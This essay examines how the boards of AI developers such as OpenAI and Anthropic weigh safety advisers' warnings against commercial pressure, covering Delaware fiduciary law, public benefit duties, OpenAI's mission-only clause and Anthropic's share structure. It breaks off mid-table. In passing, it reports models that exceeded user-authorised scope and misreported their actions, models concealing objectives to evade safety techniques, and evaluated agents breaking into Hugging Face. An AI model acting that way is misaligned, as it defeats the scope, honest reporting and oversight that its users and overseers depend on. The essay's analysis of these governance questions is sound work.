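# How the board of a commercial AI developer should handle safety advisers' warnings that conflict with commercial pressure

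## Who decides in a company, and where safety advisers stand

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them. Before a new model goes on sale, some of their staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the people it works for. As safety advisers, these staff recommend what to do about the risks they find, but someone else makes the final decision. The decision is hard when the advisers think a model is not ready but the company has already planned its business around selling it.

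Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, sketches a conflict between safety advice and commercial pressure. The company has promised customers a delivery date and reserved the computing capacity to serve them. The safety team asks for more testing, the sales team wants to ship, and the finance chief can see the quarter's revenue falling short. Whoever has to choose is under the authority of the board of directors, the body that legally governs a company, appoints its chief executive and can overrule management.

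### From stockholders to staff

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules are the usual ones. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. Stockholders own the shares but do not run the company. Open Casebook stresses this in its textbook for law students because people tend to assume the reverse. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them by majority vote, usually without giving a reason. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else.

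Explaining its own structure in 2023, Anthropic pointed out that directors have reasons to favor stockholders, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and companies often pay them partly in shares. Customers and the general public have none of these powers. Even a director who cares about public safety can be removed by people who usually have money in the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed who chooses their directors. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of Anthropic's (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

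A board cannot run a company day to day. According to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*, its own work includes setting long-term plans and strategy and hiring and firing the executives, and some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. The board delegates most other work, either to a committee of directors, which may then use nearly all of the board's powers for that task, or to the company's officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers. OpenAI and Anthropic ordinarily leave the release of a model to their officers. A board can usually take back a decision it has delegated, but someone has to tell the directors when a decision may need their attention.

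### Care, loyalty and the courts' deference

Directors owe the company and its stockholders two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. If a board votes to buy a warehouse after a ten-minute talk, without opening a surveyor's report that describes a cracked foundation, the directors may have breached this duty even if they meant well. They only need to read what is material to the decision, but under Delaware law they should read it critically. Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they reviewed, how hard they questioned it and whether they sought expert advice. However, a court will generally step in only for gross negligence, which is a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company may also include a clause in its charter (its founding legal document) that exempts directors from paying damages for breaching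 the duty of care.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. A director who owns an office building and gets the company to rent it at an inflated price has broken this duty, and no charter clause can excuse it. The duty also forbids directors to break the law for profit. Delaware's courts have derived from it a duty of oversight, which covers how boards watch for serious risks and respond to warnings.

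Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith decided properly. Suppose the board of a bakery chain studies a new city, takes advice, opens ten shops there and loses money on every one. The stockholders can vote the directors out, but a court will not consider whether the expansion was a good idea.

The presumption protects an informed and disinterested board that delays a model launch and, in general, one that launches over an adviser's objection. Directors' legal protection therefore depends much more on how they reach the decision than on what they decide. Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so a director who has heard only the chief executive's summary of the safety tests may be legally safe and still know rather little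 about the model.

### Advising, approving and vetoing

Saying that a safety team "signs off" on a model can refer to any of three different powers. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person holding the power does nothing.

A release can go ahead even if an adviser objects. If someone has a right of approval, the release must wait until they say yes, so they can stop it by staying silent. Someone with a veto has to refuse explicitly to stop it. A veto is therefore of little use to a person who learns of the problem after the launch, or who cannot face the conflict that a refusal would cause. A right of approval gives better protection against an inattentive holder, although it only adds paperwork if the holder always says yes.

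OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a team of internal safety leaders, advises the company's leadership under the *Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 policy that OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The group has three main options after reviewing a model's safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. Every recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, and Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group may weigh some commercial costs before management sees its advice.

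At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board holds the veto. It can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the company's safety policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment and the plans that follow from it are adequate. But Sharma notes that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. The board's role in other releases is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, could not recall an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for management to defer to the board on a particular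 release.

Most safety staff only advise, partly because of how the law assigns authority within a company. Authority starts with the board, and employees have only as much as the directors or the chief executive delegate to them. Under section 141(c), only directors can sit on a board committee, so a staff group like the SAG cannot be one. A company could still give a safety officer a veto, because Delaware lets a charter assign board powers to other people, and a board can define an officer's duties by resolution.

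The rest of the answer is a management argument: a safety adviser studies only safety, and a company needs someone who is accountable for both safety and commercial results. That is reasonable, but it works well only if the accountable person feels the consequences of a bad release about as sharply as those of a late one, and there are reasons to doubt that.

### What a delay costs

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45%, or roughly $5 billion, from the quarter before. A late model threatens this growth rather than the whole $16.8 billion, because customers keep paying for the existing models. Mowshowitz calls even the 45% disappointing and attributes it largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. This is one commentator's reading, and Mowshowitz also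 mentions claims of a seasonal dip. If the reading is right, falling behind in model quality slows revenue growth within months.

Growth matters so much because the developer has already made large spending commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power by Mowshowitz's count, or nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Those bills come due on schedule even if a release is delayed. But by the same analysis, Anthropic still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, so losing a quarter's growth would cost about 4% of the money in hand. A company in that position can afford to wait a few months, but it risks losing customers permanently and gaining a reputation among investors for missing its targets.

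Investors have become a more immediate presence at Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026. Months before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock lower simply because the company is legally required to weigh interests other than theirs. Ordinary companies face this kind of judgment too. A chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), gives the example of Samsung, which had neither built strong AI nor partnered with a startup. It lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was losing the AI race.

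The chapter mainly argues that stockholders may not be the strongest source of pressure. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, and the sums are large. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion about a year earlier. Big technology companies are often both investors and suppliers, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. An ordinary stockholder who dislikes a delay can sell, but skilled engineers can leave for a competitor, and a supplier of computing power can halt the company's work. The chapter calls such people and firms "superstakeholders", and its main evidence of their power is the reversal of the OpenAI board's 2023 decision to fire Altman. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative, but the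 incentives it describes are clear, and rules that weaken stockholders don't remove them.

### What the advisers see

Safety advisers work from material that directors rarely see in raw form. OpenAI starts with automated tests, and a score that reaches a threshold set in advance suggests that the model may have a dangerous capability. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might include having outside experts attack the model or running trials in a biology laboratory. The test results go into a capabilities report, while a safeguards report describes how severe harm could occur, how well each protection works, what risk remains and where the information is weak.

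Directors get a shorter version of the safety findings than the advisers wrote. OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* said that the company's leadership would brief the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases. The executives who choose what goes into such a briefing also have a launch to deliver. Advisers' doubts can be lost even if no one hides anything, because when a forty-page report is cut to one slide, a worrying appendix is the first thing left out.

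In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due to appear the following month in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and whether it truthfully reported what it had done. A sales demonstration would be unlikely to reveal either fault. OpenAI acted on the warning despite the planned launch. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) approved of the outcome but objected to a private company making such a choice.

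The evidence behind a safety warning is usually uncertain enough that careful, well-meaning people can disagree with the advisers. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Under the company's own framework, deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is partly a matter of "holistic judgment". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. As a result, the company said, its ability to measure how well the models are aligned (how far they pursue the goals their developers intend) might decline. Advisers may therefore have to warn of the most serious risks while the evidence for them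 is still weak.

An executive who wants to go ahead can also be sincere and have good reasons. The worrying behaviour may have appeared in only a few tests, and the safeguards would probably catch it. A less careful rival may be about to release something similar, so waiting would give up the market without making anyone safer. Anthropic has argued that commercial success pays for the large models on which its safety research depends. An equally sincere adviser can answer that tests find only some of a model's faults, and that "probably" is not good enough when the harm could be severe and permanent.

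Apart from temperament, the difference between them is who bears the consequences. A delay soon costs the company money, in figures that everyone there can see. Much of the harm from a bad release would fall on outsiders who have no contract with the developer and no say in the decision. Economists call such harms externalities, and Anthropic gave them as its reason for not relying on the standard form of corporate governance. The resulting bias toward release can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, so appointing honest people will not remove it.

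### Legal forms and the order of the work

How much a board can do about that tilt depends partly on the company's legal form. In an ordinary corporation, such as Google's parent Alphabet, the stockholders elect the directors, who generally run the business for the stockholders' benefit. A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. In a company controlled by a nonprofit, the nonprofit appoints the directors and has no stockholders of its own. OpenAI is a PBC controlled by a nonprofit.

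Whatever the company's form, the board's work follows a rough order. Directors need to know what their mandate lets them consider and who can remove them for considering it. Before the first serious dispute, they need advisers, a safety committee and a way for concerns to reach them unaltered. Once they receive a warning, they have legal duties in responding to it. The board then decides whether to release, delay or stop, and has to hold to that decision while employees and investors push against it. Courts and public officials may later examine the result. There is only a short record so far for judging which of these arrangements work.

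## What directors may and must weigh

The law of the state where a company is incorporated gives its board a default purpose, which the company's charter can add to or, within limits, replace. Promises made outside the charter carry much less weight. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out, the words were not legally binding. A promise in the charter binds the directors until the company formally amends the charter, and whoever drafts the charter can make amending it difficult.

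### The ordinary corporation

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary for-profit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must try to "maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term" for its stockholders. The quotation is from *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026), a July 2026 opinion from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. Directors may consider employees, customers and the public only as a means to that end.

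Directors may consider the long term, which gives them a good deal of room to delay a release. Waiting six weeks for more tests costs some sales, but a release that helps someone do serious harm can bring years of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. OpenAI already faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence, according to Fortune (2026). An Alphabet director can vote for a delay to avoid such costs without proving that it will pay for itself, because under the business judgment rule a court will not redo the board's estimate.

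Many directors think the law gives them less freedom than it does. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that mistaken beliefs about fiduciary duty help explain why public companies gradually drop their social commitments. They also blame takeovers. A bidder who plans to run the company less scrupulously can offer more for its shares, and each small stockholder accepts because one person's refusal would change nothing. To avoid losing control, the board adopts the more profitable policy before a bidder can. The takeover threat may be real, but a board should check with its lawyers before accepting that its duties rule out a delay.

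A 2024 case about Meta shows one limit on this freedom. A stockholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should count the damage its business did to the rest of the economy. The court disagreed, holding that directors serve stockholders as owners of "the specific firm", so harm elsewhere matters only if it eventually hurts that firm. The gap between stockholders' losses and society's is widest in the worst disasters, because stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. A catastrophe that costs society a hundred times the company's value looks no worse to them than one that merely bankrupts it.

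Directors of an ordinary corporation also cannot openly put the public ahead of the stockholders. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that craigslist's controlling directors had justified as a way to preserve the classified-advertising site's culture of community service. A director whose real concern is public safety therefore has a reason to talk about reputation and liability instead. This can work, but it makes the discussion about money, and the finance chief usually has better figures than the safety team.

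The duty is strictest when control of the company is up for sale, because the directors must then seek the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A board that had spent years building a careful release policy could be in the same position if a reckless bidder offered the most.

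SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so these Delaware cases do not govern its directors. But Texas has its own business judgment rule, and SpaceX is also a for-profit company.

### The three-way balance

A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a benefit broadly enough to include a "reduction of negative effects", so preventing harm from AI qualifies. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects, but it does not rank or weight the three.

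Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In the original 2021 charter, that statement ended "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The newer wording makes it a little easier to justify giving up something now for a later benefit. But both versions commit Anthropic to developing advanced AI as well as to being responsible about it, so an executive who wants to release a model and an adviser who wants to hold it back can both appeal to the company's purpose.

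The law accepts almost any balance directors reach properly. Under section 365(b), they satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook applied this test to MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their combined stake from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%. The board gave the decision to three directors with no stake in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser. Investors holding more than half the shares objected and asked for a stockholder vote, but the three directors approved the deal without one.

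Some of the stockholders sued, and Cook dismissed the case. They had complained that the directors did not search hard enough for a better deal, which concerned only the stockholders' own financial interests. Under the opinion, stockholders who claim that a PBC's directors were uninformed must allege that the directors failed to learn about all three interests. To challenge the directors' judgment, they would have had to allege that the company received "nothing whatsoever for what it gave", but MPower had received money it urgently needed. The opinion also frees PBC directors from the duty to seek only the best price when they sell control, so they could choose a careful buyer over one that offers more.

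The stockholders had also argued that the directors could not have balanced anything, because there was no record that they did. Cook would not infer this from a missing record and noted that the stockholders could have asked to inspect the company's books. That should give an AI developer's board only limited comfort. If an inspection found minutes showing that the directors studied a revenue forecast and never discussed the safety report, later stockholders would have the evidence that these stockholders lacked.

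Section 365 also protects directors in other ways. Directors owe no duty to members of the public because of the company's stated benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance the interests. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in that balancing. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict, so a charter clause that excuses carelessness can cover it.

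Section 365 thus gives directors wide permission to put safety ahead of profit but only a weak obligation to do so. Anthropic's board could lawfully hold back a profitable model for a year, or release it over its advisers' objections after reading them carefully. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on its progress toward the public benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring success. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. There are few precedents, since the other publicly traded PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller.

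### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation (PBC) share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In May 2025, while OpenAI was planning its restructuring, Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose leaders include a former OpenAI employee, warned that a standard PBC charter would not oblige directors to put the mission first. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later secured a partial remedy.

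Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the charter of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must require its directors to "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On those issues they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general wanted to prevent the safety mission from being "diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On all other issues, the directors still balance the mission against stockholders' interests, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

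Paragraph 8 describes the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)", which puts the board in charge of the company but allows exceptions in the charter. Under such an exception, OpenAI's charter leaves safety decisions with the board but restricts the reasons it may use to make them.

The clause is harder to reconcile with section 365, which requires directors to balance three interests and makes no exception for a charter that removes one. OpenAI would probably answer that section 141(a) lets a charter modify duties found anywhere in the same chapter of the statute, including section 365. Both attorneys general accepted the clause, but a court would make the final decision, and the MPower case did not involve a clause like it. The clause would at least be hard to repeal quietly, because it is in Article III of the PBC's charter, which the company cannot amend without the nonprofit's written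 approval for as long as the nonprofit holds its special class of shares.

The nonprofit's own directors have a broader version of the same duty. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, they must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" in everything they do, including choosing the PBC's directors and deciding whether to give up control. Nearly all of them also sit on the PBC's board. The same person may consider profit when the PBC's board discusses prices, must ignore it when that board discusses safety, and must put the mission first in every nonprofit meeting. OpenAI has to train these directors on the difference every year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) questions whether even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the roles apart.

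### One disputed release

Suppose a developer has finished a new coding model. In a few tests, the model exceeded the permissions its user had given it and then misreported what it had done. The safety advisers want another round of testing. Large customers expect the model this month, a less careful rival is about to release a similar model, and medical researchers with early access have found that the developer's model speeds up their work. Which of these reasons a director may weigh depends on the board's mandate.

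| Reason | Ordinary corporation | Anthropic's balance | OpenAI's mission-only clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A delay would lose sales | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bad release could bring lawsuits and drive away customers | Yes | Yes | No, as a cost to the company |
| The model could harm outsiders without costing the company anything | No | Yes | Yes, if it bears on the mission |
| Medical researchers would benefit sooner | Only if it adds to the company's value | Yes | Yes, if it bears on the mission |
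| Revenue from the model would pay for safety research | Only if the research adds to the company's value | Yes | Arguable |
| The rival would gain ground | Yes, as lost business | Yes, as lost business and as a danger to the public | Arguable, and only as a danger to the public |

The clause rules out financial reasons for caution as well as for speed. An OpenAI director cannot treat the cost of a lawsuit as a reason to delay a release, but the injury that led to the lawsuit would count. The mission doesn't always require caution, so the clause lets a director vote for an early release if they sincerely believe it would do humanity more good than harm.

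All three mandates would permit a delay here and would probably permit a release, but they change the argument the safety advisers have to win. At an ordinary corporation, the advisers need to persuade the board that waiting is good for the company in the long run. At Anthropic, they can admit that waiting will lose money and still ask the board to accept the loss, while at OpenAI, opponents of the delay aren't supposed to mention the loss at all.

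### Which decisions the clause covers

OpenAI has not publicly explained what it treats as a safety and security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But a disputed release clearly qualifies, because paragraph 8 covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and the committee oversees safety in both the development and the deployment of models.

Other decisions are harder to classify. Dividing computing power between safety tests and new products looks like a budget question, but it also determines how much testing the advisers can finish before launch. If directors set the budget with profit in mind, they may leave themselves thin evidence for a later mission-only decision. Military contracts are similarly hard to classify, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. The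 group also regrets that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could conflict with its mission.

The question of scope became more serious in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, before the break-in became public, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. According to Not For Private Gain, the restructuring agreements were meant to cover exactly this kind of decision.

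That is a reasonable reading of "safety and security". But employees made the decisions, and the clause described in the memorandum binds the PBC's board and the members of the committee. The memorandum does not mention the officers and staff who make most choices about testing. Directors can still be at fault for supervising them badly, but nobody applies the mission-only test directly to a decision that no director hears about.

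OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the contract that defines the committee's approval right. Its board could also agree on a list of decisions that it will always treat as safety and security issues. It is best to do this before a dispute, when nobody yet knows which side a broad definition would help.

### Commercial reasons restated as mission reasons

The clause forbids directors to consider stockholders' profits, but even if its scope were clear, an executive could nearly always find a way to connect those profits to the mission.

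The most familiar argument is that revenue pays for safety work. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers, explains its founders' view that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and commercialization. Another argument is that a delay helps less careful rivals. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI. Anthropic's mandate lets directors discuss such points openly as commercial reasons, whereas OpenAI's directors may count them on a safety issue only if they are put in terms of humanity's benefit.

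At OpenAI, someone could also argue that a higher share price is itself good for humanity, because the nonprofit owns a stake in the PBC worth close to $200 billion and has promised $25 billion for work on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit will also receive additional shares if the price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of these shares could bias the safety committee toward speed.

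These arguments may be sincere, and some may be right. A director can test them by asking what this particular release would change. If the argument is about revenue, the director should ask whether a delay would take money away from safety research. Anthropic, which still holds most of the money it has raised, could pay its safety researchers through a long delay. If the argument is about a rival, the director should ask which company it is, what it would do with its lead and whether it is less careful.

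OpenAI's published principles weaken the argument about rivals. In the OpenAI Charter, the company commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. By OpenAI's own account of its mission, losing ground to a careful rival need not harm that mission. However, the commitment is not in the PBC's legal charter, which is a separate document, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

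Directors can also ask whether the same argument would have justified every previous release. "We need the revenue" and "our rivals won't wait" are true of almost any model, whatever its tests found, so they can't show that this one is safe enough. If nobody would have raised an argument had the delay cost the company nothing, it is probably a commercial argument, even if it is presented as something else.

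A court would find it hard to enforce the clause against a director who justified a decision by the mission in good faith. The clause probably has its main effect on the board's discussions. An executive who could once just point to the quarter's revenue now has to explain how that revenue would benefit humanity, and the directors can challenge each step of the explanation.

### A broad mandate or a strict one

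One argument for a broad balancing mandate is that money will affect the board's decision whatever the charter says, and directors can judge its influence better if people can talk about it openly. A developer also needs investors, staff and computing power, and a board that ignores these needs may lose all influence over the technology. Fried and Reiter, whose paper Fortune describes, call a related danger the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter argue that such directors can hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the directors want.

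Strictness does not guarantee good judgment either. Kreps told ABC News that people in a Silicon Valley bubble really believe their work is good for humanity. Directors who share that belief could approve almost anything in the mission's name, and would have no competing interest to weigh against it.

The argument for a strict mandate is that directors who must balance several interests, without being told how much weight to give each, tend to favour whatever is easiest to measure, which is usually the cost of a delay. Asking them to consider harm to outsiders as well does little to correct this. A rule that they leave money out of the decision does more, because they can then no longer answer the safety advisers by citing the cost of waiting.

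The strict approach seems better for decisions that could cause severe and permanent harm, provided it applies only to them. OpenAI's clause limits it in this way in principle. Its directors can weigh stockholders' interests on prices, hiring and most other business, which answers much of the worry about depriving the company of support. The candour argument is harder to answer, because the clause gives people a reason to hide commercial motives. If OpenAI's directors define safety narrowly or accept every claim that revenue serves the mission, their mandate will differ little in practice from Anthropic's.

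## Who appoints and removes the directors

Courts rarely question a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, so the effect of a mandate depends heavily on who the directors are. Suppose a director votes to delay a profitable model, and the stockholders then replace that director with someone who would have released it. The successor can apply the same charter just as sincerely and reach the opposite result. The other directors will also remember the replacement the next time they vote.

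At some companies, one person can appoint and remove the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds about 60% of its votes through shares that carry extra voting rights, according to Benzinga, and Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX through a similar arrangement. If Meta's safety advisers objected to a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, they would be appealing to directors whom he can replace. Founder control can also help safety advisers, because a founder who takes their warnings seriously can protect the board from impatient investors. But if the founder is impatient, the other shareholders don't have enough votes to replace the board.

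### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's charter separates owning the company from choosing its directors. The prospectus for its November 2026 listing describes five classes of common stock, only two of which carry a financial stake.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote shared among all Class A shares | Yes |
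| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote decides the other three (reported in Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can fill those three seats without any public support. Anthropic told prospective buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark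 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares give them no vote in a board election. They and other suppliers can still matter to the board because some have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing or what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

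The founders vote their single Class F share as a group. While all seven remain, any four of them can decide how to use it. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two founders could eventually control the general vote if only three remain. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes, which means public investors decide an election only when the founders are deadlocked.

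A founder who sells or gives away nearly all of their ordinary stock keeps a say over the Class F share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens the financial reason to hurry a release but doesn't remove it. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and a fifth of those would be worth about $4 billion at the offering price of $83.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) compared the arrangement to one at Palantir, a data analysis company whose founders also control its stockholder votes. Anthropic's founders have less power over their board because the trust elects a majority of its members and the Class T share has no expiry date.

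According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms when the Class F share lapses. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this structure because it makes directors slower to respond to stockholders. That slowness could help a director who has just voted for an expensive delay. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove members of a staggered board only for serious misconduct or a similar cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

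### Choosing the trustees

The trust has places for five trustees, whom the existing trustees choose by majority vote after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Stockholders and executives have no vote on who becomes a trustee, but the notice gives the company a chance to object privately. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee that receives it. Nasdaq ordinarily requires a nominating committee to be independent of management, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board seats.

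Four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed the trustees' independence from its managers and investors. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on this structure.

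A trustee without shares has no personal financial reason to want an early release. It is less certain that the trustees can recognise a director who would understand a safety warning. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such a body may be enough if the trustees take technical advice when they choose directors and at least some of their advisers come from outside management.

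A smaller problem is that one of the five trustee seats is empty. If the four trustees split two against two, they cannot appoint anyone, including a fifth trustee who would prevent future ties.

Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, as they reportedly did before the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. It can stop them directly only in limited cases, such as when Anthropic's safety policy requires its approval of a risk report. Otherwise, the directors it chose must act.

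The trustees also need to know about a dispute in time to intervene. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary launch probably would not count, because customers use the model without receiving a copy of it. Unless the trust has negotiated broader rights to information, its members may first hear of an adviser's objection from a director or from the news.

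### Counting the votes

When all seats are filled, the trust's directors outnumber the others by one, so they lose their majority if one of their seats is empty. According to loops's reconstruction, the trust had elected three of the directors in office in early October 2026: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister, Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected.

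The trust had held the right to elect four directors since February 2026. On this reconstruction, though, its directors had outnumbered the others for only a few weeks, from Narasimhan's appointment in April until Kreps's departure.

The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. It is unclear whether this rule survived the listing. Without it, a tied motion fails under Delaware's default rule.

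Suppose the safety advisers oppose a release that the chief executive wants. All of the trust's directors agree with the advisers, and the other three support the chief executive. The outcome depends on what the board is voting on. Anthropic's officers normally decide when to release a model, so the board needs a majority to stop them. But when a risk report requires the board's approval, the officers need the votes of a majority of the board to proceed.

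| Board | Motion to stop a release | Motion to approve a risk report |
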